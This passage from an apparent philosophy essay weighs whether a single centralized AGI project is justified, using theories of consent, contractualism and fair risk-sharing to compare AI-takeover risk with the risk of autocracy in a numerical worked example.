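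A government that offers its citizens a single AGI project as their escape from a dangerous race resembles the surgeon if it could do nothing else about the race, but the employer if it could have regulated the companies and chose not to. An AI company that volunteered to become the single project would be in an even weaker position, because it helped to start the race.

The next exception is for emergencies, where Steigleder thinks that a very good chance of saving people from a relatively certain harm might justify imposing a smaller risk of serious harm on others. The worked example is far from meeting these conditions, because an AI takeover is far from certain even without the project, and the project adds more autocracy risk than it removes misalignment risk. The project also would not be a brief departure from normal life, as when an ambulance runs a red light.

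The last exception is for practices that prevent greater risks when nothing else could. Criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but Steigleder thinks they are justified because they protect everyone's rights. He adds that each person affected must be better protected with the practice than without it, so we may not endanger one group to make others safer. In the worked example, the project meets this condition only if nobody can tell in advance who would be persecuted. The founders would still have to show that a pause, or better regulation of several companies, couldn't reduce the risk as much.

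Steigleder says that with catastrophic risks it may be better to use too much force in prevention than too little. But he leaves aside preventive measures that carry catastrophic risks of their own, as a single AGI project does, so he does not apply his test to a case quite like this one.

### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström, a mathematician, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He notes that the probability is known in the taxi but not in Altman's case, that Altman was risking vastly more lives, and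 that the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the release did not cause a global catastrophe. If Häggström was right about the danger, that outcome does not justify the decision to release it, just as the empty magazine does not justify what Smith did.

The taxi analogy is less convincing for a centralized project, which has a more serious purpose than saving five minutes. Its supporters think that humanity may already be heading for catastrophe and that the project is the safer choice. They may be right, but if there were time to consult the people at risk, the danger would not excuse failing to do so.

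The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten to wipe us out even if we never build advanced AI, and that AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to state his own figure, but judges the current risk to be well into double digits, far above what he would accept. He also says that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and that they have failed to do so.

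Häggström warns against applying the parameter to each new model separately. A company that accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. By his reasoning, after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the probability that at least one of 35 releases ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. To keep the total risk below 2%, each release would need a risk below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

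The 51% total assumes that the risks of separate releases are independent. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about a single question, such as whether current training methods can ever produce a trustworthy AI, then a favorable answer means that most later releases are safe too, and the total grows much more slowly. But the warning is sound even if 51% is too high, because Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole. A centralized project also has an advantage here, since a single developer could keep a running total of the risk and stop when it reached a limit, whereas in a race each company counts at most its own releases.

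A Faust parameter, however, measures only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk to his own life, but that gives him no authority to impose it on a neighbor who would accept only 0.1%. If everyone has to agree, the most cautious person on Earth sets the limit. The parameter also covers only extinction, while a centralized project would exchange one danger for another. Reasonable people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to accept that exchange, because they have different views of how bad an autocracy would be.

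### Why medical consent does not scale

In medicine, a doctor explains the treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it. This works because her refusal affects only her own treatment. Nobody can exempt a single person from the consequences of an AGI project, so one person's refusal either stops the project for everyone or has no effect.

Häggström cites Hansson, who described the dilemma in a 2006 paper on informed consent outside medicine. Giving every affected person a veto would in practice prohibit any project that affects many people, and with it much of the technological progress that has made us richer. Giving them anything less leaves some of them unable to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong has examined the same problem for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. A government that dims sunlight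 to cool the planet can't exempt individual objectors. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest parallel to superhuman AI.

A single project that anyone could veto would have no realistic chance of going ahead, since if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. But nobody consented to the race to build AGI either, and any of the world's eight billion people could veto that too. A consistent rule of unanimous consent therefore forbids both the race and the single project, and leaves only a halt to dangerous AI development. Some people will regard this as the rule's great merit. But if a halt is impossible, the rule forbids every available option and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

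Defenders of the project might compare humanity to an unconscious patient. Doctors treat such a patient without asking because she can't answer and would almost certainly agree. But humanity is awake. Consulting it would be slow and expensive, which isn't the same as impossible. And doctors may not presume consent when they have good reason to expect a refusal, as the founders would from people whom any likely autocrat would persecute. (Whether people would agree under ideal conditions is another matter, which the next section takes up.)

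Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, but he thinks companies still need democratically legitimate collective consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

Requiring a vote is much more realistic than requiring unanimity, but a vote may not protect the people whom the project endangers. If everyone in the worked example voted to minimize their own expected loss, the project would win by 90% to 10%, and the 10% who lost would be the people it endangers. An American election would also exclude the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States.

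A vote for the project would also be harder to take back than ordinary consent. A patient can stop treatment halfway through, and voters can dismiss a government at the next election. If the project led to a permanent autocracy, that option would be lost to the people who voted and to their descendants, who never had a vote. Even unanimous approval today wouldn't give people the continuing control that makes consent valuable.

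Some weaker demands still hold despite these difficulties. Those who impose a serious risk should have to show that it is justified, with evidence that outsiders can check. They should tell those at risk honestly what the risk is, even if nobody gets a veto. They should also look for an option that imposes less risk, and keep the project reversible for as long as they can, so that people who come to regret it can still end it. Robert Nozick would add that they must compensate the people they endanger, a proposal that belongs with the theories of fair distribution.

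### The charge that AI companies already act without consent

This became a public argument in September 2026. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

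Unusually, senior people at the company largely agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is greater than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Their agreement makes the charge about consent harder to answer, because a company that believes its work might kill everyone can't claim it didn't know it was imposing a risk. It doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

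The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" that a company shouldn't decide on in its internal chat. He also said that anyone who wants to compress the timeline for aligning AI should first be far more certain that no safer path exists.

A public project would partly answer the objection about who decides. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing about the resignation in the Indian Express, point out that voters can remove governments and challenge laws, while citizens can't see into AI companies and have little or no influence over them. A legislature that debated and authorized a project would have a much better claim to act for its citizens than a board of directors would. The claim would be weaker if the project were secret, as a military one might be, and it wouldn't extend to foreigners.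 It would also depend on working elections and courts, which an autocrat would destroy first, so promising people that they can vote a government out isn't enough to reassure them about the risk of autocracy.

Coxon's demand for greater certainty applies equally to a public project. He said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel compelled to go first because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. The usual case for a centralized project rests on the same belief, with a government or a chosen developer in Anthropic's place. A government that reasons this way needs evidence that it is more trustworthy than its rivals and that it can't persuade them to stop.

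### Who is wronged in the worked example

The persecuted tenth have the clearest complaint. For each of them, the project is equivalent to the 1% chance of death that the taxi driver proposed, but without the benefit of arriving five minutes earlier. They haven't agreed to the project and would have no reason to.

The nine tenths haven't consented either, so on the strict view the founders wrong them too. A surgeon who operates without a patient's consent likewise wrongs her, even if her health improves. Many of the nine tenths might refuse if asked, because they value their freedom more highly than the worked example assumes.

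It seems wrong, though, to treat the two groups' complaints as equal. A member of the nine tenths who shares the founders' values can object that the founders should have asked her, but she would have said yes. A member of the persecuted tenth can also object to what the founders did. A theory based only on whether people consented can't explain this difference, because nobody in either group consented.

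## The view that the project must be justifiable to each person

Everyone in the worked example can complain that nobody asked her, but a member of the persecuted tenth can also complain that the project makes her life more dangerous. The founders owe her a better explanation than that other people will gain more than she loses. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his theory of right and wrong, called contractualism, on this idea. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Despite the name, the test is whether we could defend the act to each person, not whether people would agree to it in an imaginary negotiation.

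### Comparing people one at a time

Scanlon imagines that Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, has had an accident during a World Cup match and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. If enough people are watching, their total annoyance exceeds his pain. Scanlon thinks you must free Jones however large the audience is.

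Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that two rules produce this verdict. Under the individualist restriction, a person may object to a principle only for reasons of her own, such as what it would do to her, so the viewers can't pool their complaints. Under the greater burden principle, you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. We therefore compare Jones with each viewer separately, and no viewer's complaint comes close to his.

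One reason to forbid pooling the viewers' losses is that nobody suffers the total, since each viewer misses only fifteen minutes of football. It also seems disrespectful to tell someone in agony that we are weighing his pain against strangers' entertainment. But most of us think five deaths are worse than one, even though no one suffers more than one of them, so contractualists have to explain why numbers sometimes matter.

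Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* clearly explains Scanlon's argument for cases in which the complaints are equally strong. Suppose you can save either one stranger or two others. If you toss a coin, you do exactly what you would have done with one person on each side, so the additional person can object that you acted as if she weren't there. You should therefore save the two, and this conclusion doesn't require adding anyone's claim to anyone else's. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument succeeds, and the answer matters a good deal when the two sides are as evenly matched as in the worked example.

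### Judging each person's prospects

Jones is certain to suffer if you do nothing, whereas an AGI project would only change people's chances of suffering, so we need a way to measure how strong a complaint a chance of harm gives someone. Ex ante contractualists measure it by how much the act changes the person's prospects, judged before the outcome is known. On this view, a one-in-a-hundred chance of death gives you a complaint about a hundredth as strong as certain death would.

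The leading defense of this view is *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks we may choose the second. Although about a thousand children will probably die, it is the better gamble for every child, and we can tell each of them so.

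Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, starts with a case in which only one child is sick and her guardian would choose a risky vaccine for her sake. A second child in the same position creates no conflict between the two, so we should choose the vaccine for both, and likewise for a third. It would be odd if choosing it became wrong at the ten-thousandth child, when none of the children has any reason to want a different decision.

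In Frick's other version of the case, the vaccine works perfectly for 999,000 children but is certain to fail for a thousand whose names we know. Each of those thousand can object that they are certain to die. That objection easily outweighs another child's complaint about a limp, so we must use the first vaccine. The same number of children die in both versions, but only this one includes people to whom we can't justify the choice.

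The main objection is that this makes too much depend on whether we know who the victim is. Steuwer discusses Michael Otsuka's example of a comet bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. If the government stops it one way, Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, will lose his leg. Another way will release dust over California's forty million people and kill exactly one of them, whose genes make her vulnerable. As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying, which is no worse than the risk of crossing a road. On Frick's view, the government should therefore release the dust and let someone die to save Bob's leg. Rüger, another critic of Frick, rejects this priority for identified lives and thinks contractualists should look at outcomes instead.

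Steuwer also considers each person's prospects, but he uses different facts to determine them. The Californian with the vulnerable genes is already a particular person, and the dust is certain to kill her. He calls such a victim "doomed" and gives her complaint its full weight, even though nobody can identify her. If a truly random process chose the victim, she would be "luckless" instead, because she would have had an excellent chance of escaping. In that case he would let the government impose the risk on the Californians to save Bob's leg.

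In the worked example, an ex ante contractualist compares a member of the persecuted tenth, whose expected loss is 1 point higher with the project, with a member of the nine tenths, whose expected loss is 1 point higher without it. Their complaints are equally strong, so comparing people one at a time doesn't settle whether the project is permissible. If Scanlon's argument about the additional person works, the founders can match each of the 800 million people in the persecuted tenth with someone in the nine tenths. That leaves 6.4 billion people in the nine tenths unmatched, so the project is permissible. If the argument fails, perhaps neither option is better, or perhaps the founders have to hold a lottery.

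There is also a case for breaking the tie the other way. With several projects, someone in the persecuted tenth already has the worse prospects: an expected loss of 0.15 units against 0.125. Many people think a complaint counts for more when the person making it would be badly off anyway. Even a small extra weight for this reason would make the persecuted person's complaint the strongest, and the single project would be wrong.

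The tie also depends on the exact figures invented for the example. Suppose the project lowered the probability of an AI takeover to 7.5% instead of 7%. Each person in the nine tenths who are not persecuted would gain half a point, and each person in the persecuted tenth would lose 1.5 points. The project would still reduce total expected harm, by 24 million units, but it would clearly fail the person-by-person test. If the project adds 4 points of autocracy risk, it must remove more than 2.2 points of misalignment risk to lower total expected harm, and at least 3 points to avoid giving the persecuted the strongest complaint. A consequentialist and an ex ante contractualist would disagree about any such project that removes between 2.2 and 3 points.

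### Agreement that depends on ignorance

If nobody could tell who would be persecuted, everyone would stand to gain 0.8 points from the project, and anyone who understood the figures and cared only about her own expected loss would agree to it. Such agreement would be the best substitute for consent that the founders could get, and on Frick's view it would make the project easy to justify.

But Steuwer doubts the value of hypothetical consent that people would give only because they lack information. He describes a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, and the doctor doesn't know who has which. Each treatment would help one patient and harm the other. The doctor knows that she must favor one patient over the other, so there is a conflict between them, even though Deborah and Eric have identical prospects given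 what she knows.

Similarly, if the people most likely to control the project already despise some minority, members of that minority face a greater danger than everyone else, whether or not anyone has noticed, and would refuse the project if they knew. The hypothetical agreement would count for more if the autocrat's identity and hatreds depended on power struggles that haven't begun, because the eventual victims' fate would then be a matter of bad luck rather than already settled.

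Steuwer's distinction is harder to apply to the 10% chance of an AI takeover. If the 10% mostly reflects doubt about whether current training methods work, the answer may already be settled, in which case the objective chance is close to either 0% or 100%. Setting aside our ignorance works well when we know that someone will be harmed and don't know who, but it gives the founders no guidance when they don't know whether anyone will be harmed.

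Frick adds a condition that would constrain the founders even if starting the project was justifiable. He considers a policy of choosing a few people by lot for medical experiments that would harm them severely and benefit everyone else. The policy might be in everyone's interest before the draw, but carrying it out would mean experimenting on particular people who by then could only lose. Frick's "decomposition test" therefore requires each act to be justifiable to everyone at the time of acting. A government that founded a project when nobody could predict the victims would have to justify continuing it once it became clear whom the likely leaders hated.

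### Judging the possible outcomes

Ex post contractualists focus less on each named person's prospects and more on the positions people will end up in. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates the difference with a case about five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. The same doses could instead vaccinate five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease and die. Ex ante, Bernard faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk, so he has by far the strongest complaint. Ex post, one person dies whichever way we use the medicine, so the two complaints are equal.

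Curran discounts the complaint when nobody is certain to die. If there is a 60% chance that one of the five will catch the disease, the person who would die has 60% of a full complaint. In general, the strength of a complaint is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the act changes its probability.

The ex post view would be absurdly strict if it didn't discount complaints by the probability of harm. Curran considers a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. It would save many travelers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on her. Her undiscounted complaint about death would outweigh any traveler's complaint about a longer flight, so we could never open the route. Once we multiply her complaint by the probability that she will be killed, it is small and the flights can go ahead.

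Discounting doesn't help when a large number of people make an accident nearly inevitable. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling debris in her lifetime. We should expect about ten serious injuries. Someone is almost sure to lose an arm, and no passenger's complaint about a canceled trip is as strong as hers, so ex post contractualists seem committed to banning air travel, which is the standard objection to their view. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the ex post view is a live option despite such objections, and Endörfer thinks a promise to compensate the injured makes the view much less prohibitive.

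Steuwer adds that, on this view, whether an act is right depends on who decides. Suppose that polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger, and that a chemical can prevent this but gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance that somebody will die is 63% across the state but only about 1% in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. The discounted complaint could therefore be strong enough to make it wrong for the state to use the chemical but too weak to make it wrong for any county of that size to use it, even if all the counties together would treat exactly the same people.

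For the worked example, we can describe people by the harm that would befall them and apply Curran's rule to each position.

| Position | Probability with several projects | Probability with one project | Size of loss | Discounted complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who loses everything in an AI takeover | 10% | 7% | 1 | 3 points, in favor of the project |
| Someone whom an autocrat persecutes | 5% | 9% | 1 | 4 points, against the project |
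| An ordinary subject of an autocrat | 5% | 9% | 0.5 | 2 points, against the project |

The persecuted person has the strongest complaint. If we compare people one at a time, regardless of how many are on each side, the project is wrong, because that person's 4 points against it outweigh another person's 3 points for it.

However, this result depends on describing people by the harm they suffer. Curran allows this, but she also allows Steuwer's method of describing them by rank, as the worst-off person, the second worst-off and so on. The worst-off person loses everything in both kinds of disaster. Her probability of losing everything is 15% with several projects and 16% with one, so she has a complaint of 1 point against the single project. The same is true of everyone down to the 800-millionth rank. Below that, each person loses everything in an AI takeover and half as much under an autocracy,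 so she has a complaint of 1 point in favor of the single project. The sides are tied again, as they were ex ante.

Describing people by harm also allows someone to change the verdict by dividing a harm into narrower kinds. Suppose half the added risk of autocracy comes from a coup by politicians and half from a coup by the project's executives. "Someone whom politicians persecute" and "someone whom executives persecute" would then each have a complaint of only 2 points, and the project would pass. Nothing has changed for the victims, so this is a good reason to prefer ranks. The ex post case against the project is therefore weaker than it looks from comparing 4 points with 3.

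### Adding up claims of comparable strength

Many people accept Scanlon's verdict about Jones but wouldn't save one life over sparing a great many people terrible injuries. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgments. We may add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if they are strong enough relative to it. Enough people facing permanent confinement to bed can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with a very minor complaint can. Philosophers call this kind of view limited aggregation, or the Relevance View, and Mann (2026) defends and extends it.

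Voorhoeve bases a claim's relevance on how much concern for yourself is reasonable. You needn't give up your life to save a stranger's, and most people would say you needn't become permanently bedridden either. But you would be wrong to let the stranger die to avoid a headache. If you couldn't justify putting your own headache first, you also can't ask a rescuer to count it against her life. Once we have removed the claims that people couldn't reasonably press, we weight each remaining claim by its strength and choose the option that satisfies the greater total.

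A risk can likewise be too small to be relevant. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road. Visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a car will hit him if he crosses. He should obviously cross, so his complaint about a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to the child's complaint about a large one, even though the possible harm to each is death.

In the worked example every claim is relevant. Nobody would be obliged to take on a 1-point risk of losing everything in order to spare a stranger the same risk. Judging ex ante, we can therefore add up 7.2 billion claims of 1 point for the project and 800 million claims of 1 point against it, and the project wins. Judging ex post by harm, the totals are:

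- in favor of the project, 8 billion × 0.03 = 240 million units
- against the project, (0.8 billion × 0.04) + (7.2 billion × 0.02) = 32 million + 144 million = 176 million units

The difference is 64 million units, the same as in the consequentialist's sum, because no claim was excluded as too weak. Excluding the ordinary subjects' 2-point complaints would favor the project even more.

Contractualism with limited aggregation does not protect the minority in the worked example. Limited aggregation prevents small gains to many people from outweighing a grave loss to a few, but here each member of the majority stands to gain as much as each member of the minority stands to lose. It would protect a minority whose members each stood to lose much more than each member of the majority stood to gain. Suppose the persecuted numbered one million and each lost 10 points, while everyone else gained a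 hundredth of a point. Total expected harm would fall, since gains of about 800,000 units would outweigh losses of 100,000. But it would be wrong to let someone face a one-in-ten chance of death to avoid a one-in-ten-thousand chance yourself. The majority's claims would therefore be irrelevant, and the project would be impermissible.

Joe Horton has presented a well-known weakness of limited aggregation as a dilemma. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* explains that, on one horn, the losing side can win after we add claims to both sides, even if the claims added to it are fewer and weaker. Suppose a million people who would each lose a finger outweigh a thousand who would each lose a leg. We then add two people who would die to the first group and one person who would be paralyzed to the second. If a finger is irrelevant next to paralysis, the million fingers no longer count. The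 second group now wins, because a thousand legs, which are relevant even to death, outweigh two deaths. The paper argues that the dilemma isn't fatal, but the dilemma still gives the founders a reason to be suspicious if the project becomes permissible only when someone combines it with other policies.

### When disaster strikes everyone or nobody

Air travel will certainly injure a few people, whereas an AI takeover would harm everyone or not happen at all. Steuwer isolates this difference by comparing three ways of exposing each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million chance of death. In the first, a roulette wheel selects exactly one person to die. In the second, each Californian faces a gun that fires independently of the rest, so there is a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. In the third, the government releases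 a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everyone in the state and otherwise harms no one.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case, and each Californian has the same prospects, so an ex ante contractualist treats the cases alike. An ex post contractualist must treat them differently. The roulette wheel's victim has a full complaint, so we could not use the wheel to save someone's leg. With the gas, even the worst-off person has only one forty-millionth of a complaint, so we could release it to save the leg. Steuwer thinks this undermines the ex post view, whose supporters usually accuse their opponents of neglecting unidentified victims.

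Curran accepts that the cases differ and draws a broader conclusion about catastrophic risk. She imagines a philanthropist named Arthur who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and Arthur's donation would halve it. On average, the research would save fifty lives. Curran argues that anyone skeptical of aggregation must still tell Arthur to save the ten.

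The ex ante part of her argument is that each patient faces almost certain death, while each citizen would gain a reduction in risk of five in ten million. This reduction is far smaller than the risk Harry should take to save the child, so the citizens' claims are irrelevant. Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about donors who must choose between distributing malaria nets and slightly reducing the risk of human extinction.

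The research reduces the expected deaths from a hundred to fifty, but Curran points out that no possible outcome contains either number of deaths, because the catastrophe kills either all hundred million citizens or none. To judge ex post, Arthur therefore has to compare a hundred million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995%, with ten that are hardly discounted at all. If he chose the research, he couldn't tell the patients that somebody else would otherwise have died, because he would be almost certain that nobody would. If the citizens' risks were independent, he would expect to save about fifty actual people, and he could justify the research to the patients.

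One reply is that Arthur should decide which complaints are relevant before he discounts them. A citizen's death is obviously relevant to a patient's death, so he could add up all hundred million complaints, then discount the total, and the research would win. Curran (2025) responds with the remote island example in *Longtermism and aggregation*, the published version of her paper. If we decided relevance first, the travelers' convenience would be irrelevant to the inhabitant's death, so even the tiniest risk to her would forbid the flights. Her response is effective against that procedure, but it doesn't make her verdict about Arthur easier to accept.

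A more troubling reply is that, under Curran's rule, making a disaster ten times as deadly and a tenth as likely weakens every victim's complaint tenfold, even though the expected deaths stay the same. Suppose a project offered everyone a guaranteed benefit worth a tenth of a life and carried a 4% chance of ruining 800 million people. An ex post contractualist who never adds up complaints would permit it, since 0.04 is less than 0.1. She would forbid a project with the same benefit that was certain to ruin one unknown person, though few people would think that project more dangerous.

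Curran says her argument would probably also count against much of what we now do to prevent natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as a reason to reject limits on aggregation. She still thinks that a plausible theory shouldn't allow us to let one man die to spare train passengers a delay, and that it should at least permit us to work against catastrophes. She tentatively concludes that perhaps no theory can do both consistently.

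Curran's argument doesn't show that reducing misalignment risk is too weak a reason to create a single project. Nobody in the worked example resembles Arthur's patients, because nobody is certain to die under either arrangement. Neither the founders nor a member of the persecuted tenth can point to a certain harm, whether a death without the project or her own persecution because of it. The reduction in risk is also 60,000 times as large as the one Arthur can achieve, at 3 percentage points rather than five in ten million. Curran says that the citizens' claims are weak mainly because Arthur can do so little about the danger, not because the danger was small to begin with. If a single project lowered misalignment risk by only a few in a million, her argument would fully apply to it.

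The ranked ex post test gave the same answer as the ex ante test because both disasters are all-or-nothing. In an AI takeover everybody loses, and under an autocracy the same tenth always fares worst, so we learn nothing from a person's rank that we don't already know from her group. If the risks were independent from person to person, the project would almost certainly spare about 240 million people from death and expose about 32 million more to persecution. Both groups would contain people with a full complaint, and the strongest complaints would again be equal.

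### People who are not yet born

Future generations matter much less on this view than they did in the consequentialist's sum. Rethink Priorities argues that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, so she has almost no ex ante claim on us, and a trillion such people can't combine their claims into a strong one. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran likewise argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main moral priorities. A founder who accepts these arguments can't defend a dangerous project by appealing to the vast number of lives that might follow ours.

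But it also removes an argument against the project. Ex post, someone born into the fifth generation of a permanent autocracy could have at most the same 4-point complaint as someone the autocrat persecuted in his first year. If we may never add complaints together, an autocracy that lasts a thousand years is no harder to justify than one that lasts a single lifetime. Limited aggregation avoids this conclusion because it lets the later victims' complaints count too. With two generations under autocracy, the complaints against the project would total 352 million units and outweigh the 240 million in its favor, provided we count only people who are born and set aside the non-identity problem.

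## The view that risk must be fairly shared and paid for

In the worked example, the single project leaves each member of the persecuted tenth 0.01 units worse off and everyone else 0.01 units better off. The winners outnumber the losers nine to one, so they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Some philosophers think that sharing the risks and benefits fairly, or requiring those who gain to compensate those who lose, makes it permissible to endanger people.

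### Exchanging risks

If people have a defeasible right not to be exposed to risk, we need to know what defeats it. Hansson (2004) works towards an answer in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, using the example of road traffic. If others were allowed to endanger you only for your own benefit, nobody could drive. But if everyone may drive, we each accept some danger from others in exchange for the use of a car, and we are all better off.

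Drivers exchange risks of the same kind, but Hansson also wants to allow less direct exchanges. Suppose a factory near your home makes something you never buy, and its fumes slightly endanger you. A distant factory makes something you do use, and it endangers someone living nearby who doesn't use it but buys what your local factory makes. Each of you bears a small risk from a factory whose product the other uses. Hansson therefore considers permitting any risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking, as long as the system works to the advantage of each person exposed.

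Hansson rejects this version because it would allow a society in which the upper class is protected while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Everyone benefits from this system, but it is plainly unfair. His final rule therefore also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person exposed to risk gets a fair share of what the system produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a system may have to remove, or compensate for, inequalities that disease and disability cause. An AGI project would have to do the same for people whom autocrats tend to persecute.

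Fairness can require us to accept more expected deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man. The persecuted tenth are in a similar but much milder position, since the project raises each person's risk by only one percentage point.

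Taken alone, the project fails Hansson's test because it works to the tenth's disadvantage. Its founders could reply that he judges whole systems, and that the same people benefit from medicine, electricity and other risky technologies. They could add that AI might one day cure these people's diseases, a benefit that the worked example leaves out. This reply has some force, but if the founders can count modern medicine in the project's favor, they could justify almost anything they did to a minority. They should at least have to show that people couldn't get the same benefits without this risk.

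Traffic is also a convincing example of a fair exchange of risks for reasons that don't apply to a centralized AGI project. A pedestrian who resents drivers can get a car, but a centralized project would bar everyone else from developing AGI. Drivers also go on exchanging risks for decades, and voters can change the rules of the road during that time. If the project led to a permanent autocracy, the exchange would end just after one side had received its benefit. A race between companies is hardly better by this standard, because the developers endanger one another and everyone else, while most people don't endanger the developers in return.

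### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) distinguishes people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it and people exposed to it. One person can have several roles. A climber who picks a dangerous route for the view has all three. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends looking for ethically troubling combinations of roles.

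Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, use these roles to examine AI systems. They borrow a list of relationships from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who calls it an externality when one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk. This creates a moral hazard, since people are more willing to take risks when someone else will bear the losses. By contrast, Microsoft decided to take on risk for its customers' benefit when it promised to cover their legal costs if work they made with its AI tools turned out to infringe copyright.

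The leaders of a single AGI project would have more reason to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI than to prevent autocracy. If misaligned AI killed everyone, they would die too, so they have as much reason as anybody to prevent it. Autocracy is an externality, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The leaders would decide how strong the checks on their own power should be, would gain the most if those checks failed, and would be the least exposed to the harm. Autocrats do purge their allies, so a leader couldn't be sure of benefiting, but her chances would be far better than an ordinary citizen's.

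Suppose a leader expects to lose nothing under an autocracy. The project lowers her chance of dying in an AI takeover by 3 percentage points, so for her own sake she should favor it however much it raises the risk of autocracy. Someone in the nine tenths should stop favoring it once that risk rises by 6 points, and someone in the persecuted tenth once it rises by 3. A leader can therefore choose badly for everyone else without being wicked, if she judges the project by how it affects people like her.

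Executives of competing companies also decide what risks to take and benefit from taking them, while the public is exposed to the harm. But each executive could end up living under a competitor's autocracy, so they have a selfish reason to watch one another. The leaders of a single project would have no competitors, so somebody else would need to watch them.

Wolff also describes relationships in which the person who decides, often a regulator, neither benefits from the risk nor bears it. Nobody could be that detached about AGI, but a regulator who would have to live under the autocracy is still a better judge of how much risk to allow than a leader who might run it. According to Douglas and colleagues, whoever decides about a risk may also be liable for it, and so have to compensate the people it affects.

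### Why we don't let people do anything they can pay for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave compensation a central place in political philosophy. He imagines a territory where most people pay one private agency to protect them, while a few independents enforce their own rights. An independent who thinks one of the agency's clients has robbed him might punish the wrong person. If the agency waits to see whether he was right, he may already have killed the client. The agency therefore needs to know whether it may stop people from doing things that might wrong someone but might not.

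Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. We could forbid others to cross it, or let them cross as long as they compensate her. He says compensation is full if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been if the other person hadn't acted. It isn't obvious what would be wrong with letting people do anything they like to her as long as they compensate her fully.

His main answer is that compensation doesn't remove fear. If the law let people break one another's arms as long as they paid in full, you would fear an attack even if you knew you would be paid. Attackers would compensate their victims, but nobody would compensate the people who spent the year in fear and were never attacked. No single attacker caused that fear, so none could be charged for it. Society therefore has a reason to forbid such attacks instead of setting a price for them.

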